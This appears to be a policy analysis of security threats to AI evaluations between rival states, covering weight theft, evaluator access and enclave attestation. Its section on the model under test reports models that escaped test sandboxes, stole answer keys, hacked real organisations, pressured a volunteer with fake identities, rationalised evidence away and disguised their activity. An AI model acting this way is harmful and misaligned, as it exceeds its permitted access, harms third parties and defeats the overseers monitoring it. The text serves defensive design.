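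*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test network to hold for a lot longer. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

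On RAND's scale, $168 is well within an amateur's budget, but few amateurs could do this kind of original security research in a weekend. A defender can therefore no longer infer much about an attacker's skill from the dollar figures. RAND's descriptions of people remain more useful because they define each level as an operation roughly comparable to a certain number of experts working for a certain time. A threat model can still specify protection against the equivalent of ten professionals working for months, whether the attacker hires them or rents a model.

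The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- No human or AI defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' built-in protections for passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

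The missing safeguards matter little when the attacker is a state, because a state that controls a developer can run the developer's model without them, as can anyone who has stolen the weights. The missing defenders matter more. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evading detection could be the model's main weakness against a network with an alert security team.

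Irregular also concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The router mistake and the absence of defenders may explain some of the difference, and the two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level.

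Some of the test's limits could make it understate what an attacker can do. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker. An intelligence agency would have all of these, so $168 and 15 hours don't show the best that a state could do.

The test does not show that a state could now steal weights from a well-designed evaluation. The models attacked a conventional office network that they could already reach. They didn't have to bribe an engineer, open a server or extract a key from a chip, which are the abilities a state brings to a treaty evaluation. A test machine with no outside connection would also deny a remote attacker the network access that the models started with. The risk is greater at the developer's own offices before the weights are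 encrypted for transfer, and on the evaluator's network, where the questions are stored between tests.

Evidence from real attacks is also more modest. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI has made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Public reports may miss what states are doing.

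For states, AI most clearly changes the cost and number of attacks. The theft calculation is sensitive to the cost of an attack, which AI lowers. If states can automate much of the work, they may no longer have to reserve their most thorough operations for a few targets a year, which weakens the case for assuming OC4 when the asset is less valuable. Percentage increases in cost also become less reassuring. A defence that made the Zero Energy attack 100 times as expensive would raise its median cost to only $16,800, a negligible sum for a government. Designers should therefore estimate the dollar cost of an attack with the defences in place, and update the estimate whenever a much more capable model appears. They can also use the same models to attack the test system themselves before either side brings in its secrets.

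## Deciding which parties count as possible thieves

RAND's scale covers an attacker's skill, money and time, but the attacker's starting position can matter just as much. The models in AISI's test, for example, started on a computer that could already reach their target. A threat model therefore also needs to list the positions an attacker could start from.

In the earlier theft calculation, the rival state was the evaluator and had an average net gain of $1.2 billion. Suppose it also hosts the test, which doubles its chance of success to 60% and cuts its cost from $100 million to $10 million (these numbers are also invented). Its average net gain rises to about $2.8 billion, although its spies and engineers are no better. It would probably also run less risk of detection, because the host owns the cameras and logs.

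### What each party can reach

The developer already has the weights, but it could steal the evaluator's prompts, reference answers and grading code. Even when the test runs on someone else's computers, the developer supplies the model and the code that runs it. Both process every prompt, and the developer could hide something in either.

The evaluator could steal the weights, the inference code and the methods behind them. Even if it never handles the weight file, its grading code runs close to that file, and some tests require access to the model's internals.

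The host can reach both sides' secrets because it has the machines before, during and after the test, including at night when the visitors are away.

A cloud company is a host that rents out computers, and it controls the software that starts each machine and divides it among customers. It is unlikely to steal on its own initiative because it would risk its reputation, but its government might order it to help with a theft, or another customer might be the attacker.

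The chip maker could steal from an evaluation without physical access to the room, because it designed the circuits, wrote the lowest layer of software and usually set up the secret keys with which each chip proves that it is genuine. A hidden flaw would be present in every chip of that type, and stolen keys could let a fake chip pass as a real one. A Chinese developer that loads its weights onto Nvidia chips has to trust an American company, and an American developer using Huawei chips would have to trust a Chinese one. The two sides also have to consider whether the chip maker might collude with the cloud company.

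Insiders need the least skill because they already have access. They include suppliers' staff as well as employees. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used previously leaked information to guess where to find the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* dates the access to the day the limited release began. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment, and a spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems.

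The group gained access to the model, but none of these accounts mentions stolen weights. Bloomberg's sources said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Even so, a threat model that lists only "the developer" and "the evaluator" would have missed these people. Each side should count everyone its suppliers let in as a possible thief, including the people who write test questions, repair servers and clean the building.

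A state outside the agreement may want both secrets, and an evaluation helps it by putting them in one place. The outside state also benefits because each side will naturally suspect the other. If a third state steals the weights during a test between the United States and China, it may never be punished, and the agreement may collapse over a theft that neither of them committed.

### When the suspect owns the building

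Most security is designed for cases where the owner of a secret also controls the place where it is kept. A bank, for example, hires its own guards and chooses its own vault. Similarly, in a commercial evaluation, the developer usually runs the model on computers it owns or rents, and can watch what the evaluator does there.

Under a treaty, the party under suspicion usually owns the building and the chips, employs the guards, and decides who may enter and when. It may also have had years to prepare the site before any inspector arrives. The usual defences are then under the suspect's control, so a camera in the server room helps the evaluator only if the evaluator can trust it.

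Moving the test to the evaluator's country only reverses the problem. A neutral country would be a better host politically, but it has its own intelligence service, and larger states may pressure it. It would also probably have to buy chips from a company in one of the rival states.

The list of suspects should therefore be longer for a treaty than for a contract. These are reasonable starting points for each:

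| Party | Two companies with an enforceable contract | Two rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often trusted not to keep the prompts | In scope, with its government's help |
| Evaluator | Trusted with limited access | In scope, with its government's help |
| Host | Trusted | In scope unless both sides trust it |
| Cloud company | Trusted | In scope if either government can give it orders |
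| Chip maker | Trusted | In scope for the side that does not control it |
| Insiders | In scope | In scope, and perhaps working for a state |
| Outside state | In scope for valuable models | In scope |
| Model under test | In scope for carelessness | In scope, and perhaps trained to steal |

Either side can ask to take a party off the list, but only the side whose secret is at risk should be able to agree. For example, the United States might trust an American cloud company, but that would not reassure a Chinese developer.

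### Deeper access and what it costs

How much an evaluator can steal depends partly on how much of the model it can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three depths.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, which might include the probability it assigns to each possible next token or some of its activations (the signals that pass between its layers). The evaluator might also be able to fine-tune the model on its own data. White-box access shows the evaluator all the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. The evaluator can also retrain the model towards any objective.

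Deeper access allows better tests. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with the token probabilities could calculate the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning can help expose a model that is holding back. Charnock and colleagues also cite white-box methods that uncovered dangerous abilities which prompting had missed.

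An evaluator with more access to a model could steal more. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator that fine-tunes the model and probes its safety filters learns how to defeat them. With activations and gradients, it may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Even with only black-box access, a thief can train a copy on the model's answers.

Longer access also helps both honest evaluators and thieves. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, though outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. A month of access gives an evaluator time to build new tests and repeat the ones that failed, but it also gives a dishonest evaluator more time to steal.

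Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards can probably contain the risk. That seems right for a company, but a non-disclosure agreement does little to deter a government, so a treaty would have to rely almost entirely on the technical and physical safeguards.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a technical safeguard called "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This protects the weights as long as the machine enforces the restriction. However, the evaluator's procedures run on a machine that somebody else may control, and a developer that could read them would learn how the evaluator looks for sandbagging. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises,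 though they call this unfeasible at present. Under a treaty, that arrangement would bring the evaluator's secrets onto the premises of the party being checked.

### RUSI's map of the risks

The most detailed public attempt to connect access with theft is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The researchers drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and security firms. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and sent drafts out for review in early 2026. Google supported the project.

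The framework has seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** an adversary gets a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an adversary learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** an adversary alters the model so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it afterwards.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** an adversary gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
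- **Accidental exposure:** somebody leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an adversary gets hold of an evaluator's login details.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access outlasts the agreed period, and an adversary uses it.

Hurel and colleagues treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other threats they describe. Their example of accidental exposure is LLaMA, a model that Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

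The matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps without being the main route, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings most relevant to theft and tampering are these, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

| What the evaluator can access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
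|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | – | High |
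| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, and that permission to change the model's internals carries the most. They recommend controls such as logins that expire, background checks, records of each session and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards.

The framework would need a lot of work before it could be used for a treaty. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but excludes government regulators and law enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates governments, which claim a right to see a model, from independent evaluators, who provide assurance, but a treaty inspector would have both roles.

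The matrix also covers only what others could steal from a developer, so it leaves out a developer that steals the evaluator's questions. It rates theft through computing infrastructure as "medium", which makes sense for a guest on the developer's machines. For a rival that owns the machines, the rating should probably be "high" by RUSI's own definition, because the infrastructure would be the rival's best route to the weights.

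The ratings are based on expert judgement and published research. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They mention model misbehaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, but concentrate on human actors. That focus began to look like a more serious omission two months after publication.

### The model under test as an adversary

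In July 2026, AI models stole the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI (2026) was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, with some safeguards turned off. It allowed them network access only through a service for installing software, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and got onto the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and took them from its database.

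A dishonest developer might attempt the same theft, but nobody at OpenAI had asked for this one. An evaluator therefore has to protect its reference answers from the model as well as from the model's owner. That includes copies held by other organisations, since these solutions were on neither the test machine nor OpenAI's network.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The security firm Irregular had built the test environment. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

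Other developers had used the same environment. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that Meta blamed the same kind of mistake at Irregular after one of Meta's models hacked another company. In an account dated 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, apparently because the site shared a name with the fictional target. One supplier's error had let models from three competing developers out of the test environment. Two states that hired the same contractor would both be exposed to its mistakes, so the threat model should also include an honest but careless contractor.

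Government evaluators can also make mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately allowed seven models internet access. In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

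AISI found no real-world harm and no attempt to break out of the test environment into its own systems. But the activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI then contained it in about an hour. In three days, a thief could have moved 20 megabytes of prompts many times over.

The incident also suggests that models can help each other. One model left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later models found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's model had left in public. If two states test their models on the same equipment, they should make sure that a model can't reach anything left over from an earlier test, whether on that equipment or elsewhere.

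It is still unclear how much the models are to blame. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, partly because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation in a fuller assessment, which also added a fourth incident. Anthropic found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

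Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When Anthropic reran it from various points in the incident, clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A host that watches for theft should therefore check what a model does on the network, regardless of its written reasoning.

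Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. But in the worst case AISI found, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI does not yet know how far the model was treating the exercise as fiction.

For a treaty, the model's motives may matter less than who trained it. The developer could train a model to pass on the evaluator's prompts whenever it finds a way out. An evaluator could prompt the model to search the test machine for its own weights. There is no evidence of either in the 2026 incidents, but both would require only abilities the models have already shown and someone who wanted to use them.

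The danger depends heavily on the test. In all of these incidents, the models had tools, a hacking task and reduced safeguards. A model that can only return text to a grading program has far fewer ways to reach other systems. But the treaty imagined earlier uses 200 computer-intrusion problems, which require the same tools that made these incidents possible. AISI now says that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. For the intrusion problems, that probably means installing any software the model needs beforehand and leaving the machine's network cable unplugged.

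## Running the evaluation in a secure enclave

Unplugging the network cable isolates the model under test from other systems, but it doesn't stop the host from opening the machine or changing its software. Chip makers designed enclaves for this problem. The test runs on the host's own computer, and the chip stops the host from reading or altering what happens inside the enclave. Both sides still have to trust someone, and rival states will find it hard to identify anyone suitable.

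### How an enclave works

Trask and colleagues explain that a dishonest host can cheat its customers in two ways. It can read their data, or it can pretend to run their program while running a different one and returning false results. In an AI evaluation, a host that reads the data can steal the weights or the prompts. A host that runs a different program could report the score of 37 that the developer wants when the true score is 60.

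The defence against both starts with the manufacturer, which burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key and a matching public key from these numbers. It signs with the private key, which never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates showing which public keys belong to genuine chips. If the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer is careless with the keys it uses to issue certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

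The chip encrypts everything an enclave keeps in memory. It creates a separate key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The host's administrators see only scrambled data, because the key sits in hardware that no software can read.

The machine measures its own software as it starts, to show which program is running. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware (the code built into the components) through the operating system to the application. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation. Changing a line in any measured layer would change it.

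Suppose the evaluator in the running example is about to send its 10,000 prompts. It sends the enclave a random number, asks for an attestation, and checks the reply:

1. The signature must lead back to one of the manufacturer's certificates.
2. The reply must contain the random number, so that the host can't reuse an old attestation.
3. Every hash must match the software that the evaluator agreed to.

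The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to encrypt the connection that carries its prompts, so only this enclave can read them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights, so neither side has to rely on the other's verdict.

A matching hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software behind it does. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the programmers publish the source code and arrange the build process so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it can expose a substitution. For software that nobody can rebuild exactly, *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes building the program inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the source code to the finished file. Someone checking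 the hash then doesn't have to trust whoever runs the build, but still has to trust the enclave's hardware.

Attestation covers only what the designers chose to measure. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses enclaves to process messages without being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in this system. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. The firm's first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. For a treaty evaluation, that would include any settings file or start-up command the host can edit. Meta needed outsiders to find these mistakes even in a product built for a huge number of users, so a system built for one agreement would need at least as much checking.

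### From one chip to 72

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend from the main processor to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia does this. Each GPU has its own key fused into it and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The main processor and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also switches off its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what it is doing.

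In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that this worked only on a single GPU, which ruled out large models. The standard H100, the chip they discussed, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the running example would need at least 13 of them.

That limit no longer applies, because Nvidia has since added a mode that puts eight H100 or H200 GPUs, and the four switches connecting them, inside one enclave. For speed, this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links too. In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) still listed support for only a single Blackwell B200, but a user later confirmed that eight worked together, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the running example.

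Nvidia describes its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, as a single protected domain. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia announced the rack at the CES trade show in 2026, and the company now lists it as in full production. Nvidia also offers a version of its enclave technology for AI developers who want to run their models on other companies' computers without giving those companies access to the models.

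The enclave's protection reduces speed only slightly. In Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a model with 397 billion parameters running on Blackwell hardware produced between 1% and 7.5% fewer tokens per second with the protection on, depending on the load.

Size and speed are therefore no longer good reasons to reject enclaves. But adding more chips to the enclave doesn't address Scher and Thiergart's larger concern, that the chips have had little testing, and it may give an attacker more parts to target.

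### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to compare signed hashes of a model at the test and in deployment now has a working prototype. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built one at the University of Cambridge. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data.
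2. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. When the developer deploys the model, it does so in another enclave, which fetches the statement from the log. The enclave hashes the weights that the developer loads and stops if they differ from the tested ones.
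4. Each answer to a user comes with a signature that links the question, the answer, the model and the score.

Under a treaty, an inspector could check the deployed model without seeing its weights, by sending it an ordinary question and confirming from the signature that the tested weights had produced the answer.

The hash also has to cover the inference code, because the same weights can perform very differently when run with different software. A developer could test a model with code that cuts its reasoning off after a minute, then deploy it with code that lets it reason for an hour, and a hash of the weights alone would be the same in both cases.

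Compression causes a similar difficulty because it changes a model's hash. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which use ordinary processors with limited memory. They tested Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had to compress its weights to four bits each. The prototype can also compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the full model's hash to the compressed model's.

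That statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it is as capable as the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed version on a GPU scored 58.9%, though the two versions also differed in how much text they could take in at once. In the example agreement, states must give notice of any model that solves more than 40 of 200 intrusion problems. A drop of the same proportion would reduce 42 solved problems to 37, and the developer could then avoid reporting a model that exceeds the threshold. The test should therefore use the model in exactly the form the developer deploys.

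The larger GPU enclaves make that practical, and they should also be much cheaper to run than the Cambridge prototype. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with $0.12 and 202 tokens a second for the GPU without an enclave. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and Nvidia's measurements suggest it could be lower.

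The political difficulty may be harder to reduce. The comparison works only if the deployed model also runs in enclaves, which Scher and Thiergart suggest writing into the agreement. Every data centre that serves the model would then need suitable chips, and a rival's inspectors would have a standing right to demand attestations from them.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

Enclaves could also solve the old problem of protecting evaluators' secrets. A position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argued that existing methods of external testing did too little to protect both sides' secrets, and that evaluators' secrets were the least protected. On 27 August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac,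 Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Another non-profit, OpenMined, supplied PySyft, the software that handled the exchange. For the AVERI test, the model ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100.

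An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the host, but this one also had to protect two customers from each other. This is easy if both customers can read all the code. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs which is larger, and deletes everything. Both check the attestation, then upload their balances.

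In a model evaluation, the code itself may contain trade secrets, so neither side can read everything that will run next to its data. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of basic public operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A party may black out part of its code if the software confirms that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed allow-list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator then knows that the developer's hidden code can't send the prompts out of the enclave, even without knowing what the code computes. The same rule applies to the evaluator's hidden code, but that code might still hide pieces of the weights in the results, which are allowed to leave.

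The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gains no other privilege.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks the enclave's software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a fake version of its model or prompts for the other to practise on.
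5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the allow-list, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff grade them. So the enclave released the answers themselves, which expose more of the model than a score would. Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which was no longer the main obstacle.

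In the pilot, the allow-list worked less well than designed because it did not cover the Gemini software that AVERI had accepted without inspecting. The pilot therefore did not fully test the part of the protocol that matters most when neither side trusts the other's code.

### What changed after the 2024 pilot

The Gemini evaluation grew out of a very small trial run two years earlier, on which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this earlier test.

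| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot (AVERI test) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI |
| Model | GPT-2, a public model from 2019 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts that no model had processed |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
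| Attestation services | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google's, with Nvidia's software for the GPU |
| Code hidden from the other side | None | Some of Google's inference code |

Neither side had a real secret to lose in the 2024 pilot, so it mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the machines. Both sides approved all the code, and the evaluator could see the model's design. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

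The 2026 pilot did put real secrets into an enclave, but the earlier pilot is the better model for a treaty in one respect, because Anthropic did not own the cloud that ran its test, whereas Google was both the developer and the host. Commercial services are appearing too. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave-based computing, describes a "verifiable clean room" where a laboratory brings its weights and an auditor brings the test.

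### Who would have to collude

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave doesn't remove the need for trust. In their threat model, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. The cloud company has the machine but not the secrets inside the chip. The chip maker can issue certificates and may know how to defeat its own design, but it doesn't have the machine. Each would risk its business by helping the other, so an ordinary customer can reasonably assume that they won't.

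In the pilot, Google could in principle have reached the prompts without help from Intel or Nvidia, because it had three other possible routes:

- **The uninspected code.** The attestation can contain the correct hash of a program whose contents the evaluator has never read. If Google had hidden a way to send out the prompts in that program, the hash would still have matched.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside can repeat it and get the same file.
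- **The attestation check.** The pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

Nothing suggests that Google used any of these, and Trask and colleagues list all three as future work. Using them would also have been odd, since Google had set up the pilot to make its test results more credible.

The pilot still protected AVERI against the most likely threats between cooperating organisations. A curious administrator at Google Cloud, or an outside attacker who had broken into its systems, could not simply read the prompts from memory, and nobody could accidentally copy them from a server log into the next model's training data. But the pilot offered much less protection against a deliberate decision by Google's management. The security firm NCC Group (2025) made the same distinction when it reviewed Private AI Compute, a different Google system for handling users'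 data. It judged that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so."

The pilot is weaker evidence that enclaves can protect weights. Gemini stayed in Google's own cloud, so Google needed the enclave only to keep the weights from evaluators who could not enter the building or control the host's software. A developer that sends its model to a rival's data centre would depend on the enclave far more.

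It also did not establish whether the tested model was the one the public uses, because none of the seven steps compares the weights in the enclave with those in the deployed service. A contract between companies might cover this, but a treaty protocol would need the hash comparison from the Cambridge prototype.

### When a state controls the cloud or the chip maker

The no-collusion assumption depends on companies' incentives, which a government can override with an order. In *Move fast, make shit*, the blogger deeglaze values enclaves because they prevent a trustworthy host from complying with a secret demand. That works when the demand reaches only the host, but a rival state may be able to give orders to the developer, the host and the chip maker at once.

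The evaluator's position depends on which of them the developer's state controls:

| Under the developer's state | What still protects the evaluator's prompts |
|---|---|
| Developer only | The host and the chip maker, as in a commercial test |
| Developer and cloud company | The chip, if the evaluator can check all the software and the attestation itself |
| Developer and chip maker | An independent host, which can guard the machine and restrict its connections |
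| All three | Nothing in the protocol |

If the state controls all three, it doesn't need an enclave. It can create a key pair on an ordinary computer and have the chip maker issue a genuine certificate for it. When the evaluator asks for an attestation, the computer signs the expected hashes and the evaluator's random number. All the checks succeed, so the evaluator sends its 20 megabytes of prompts over a connection that the state can decrypt. The state could forge the score in the same way.

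A state that controls only the chip maker has a harder task. It could use a false certificate to impersonate the enclave, but it would also have to intercept the evaluator's connection. Or it could put a flaw in the lowest layers of the chip's software, which the manufacturer keeps closed. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that these layers are identical for every customer, so a host can't change them to target one victim. But a state might accept a flaw in every chip as long as nobody else knew about it.

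A state that controls both the developer and the cloud company is in much the same position as Google was in the pilot. The evaluator can close the pilot's three gaps by verifying the attestation with its own software, insisting on reproducible builds, and allowing only code that is readable or allow-listed to run. None of this requires a new chip, though the developer could have to rebuild much of its inference code. A developer that refuses may have an honest reason, such as protecting its methods, but the evaluator would still be unwise to send its prompts.

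The parties could also use chips from more than one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that they could run the same test on several kinds of enclave and let each side decide which attestation to trust. This makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose the United States and China run the test on an American chip and a Chinese one, and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised (an invented figure). There is a 1% chance that both are compromised, which would let a cheat forge two matching scores, and a 19% chance that at least one leaks. The evaluator could limit its own loss by sending only a sample of prompts to the second machine, but the developer would have to send the whole model to both.

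Dividing control of a single machine between the rivals may protect secrets better. If a Chinese company hosts the test on American chips, China controls the building and the United States has influence over the chip maker, so neither can arrange the collusion that Trask and colleagues worry about without the other's help. The Chinese side would still have to worry about a hidden flaw in the chip, though keeping the machine off any outside network could make the flaw harder to exploit. The American side would have to worry that the host could attack the chip directly, using the best equipment the Chinese government owns.

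## Deciding whether physical attacks are in scope

The host of an evaluation can attack an enclave through software, or open the server and attack the hardware. Intel and AMD design their enclaves to withstand a host that controls the software, but they promise very little against a host that tampers with the memory.

Whether physical attacks are in scope is the most important difference between the threat model of a commercial protocol and that of one rival states could use. A commercial protocol can reasonably exclude them, because the machine sits in a cloud company's guarded building and the company has little to gain from opening it. Under a treaty, the building's owner may be the party the enclave is meant to stop. In that case, a protocol that excludes physical attacks gives no protection against the easiest method available to the most likely thief.

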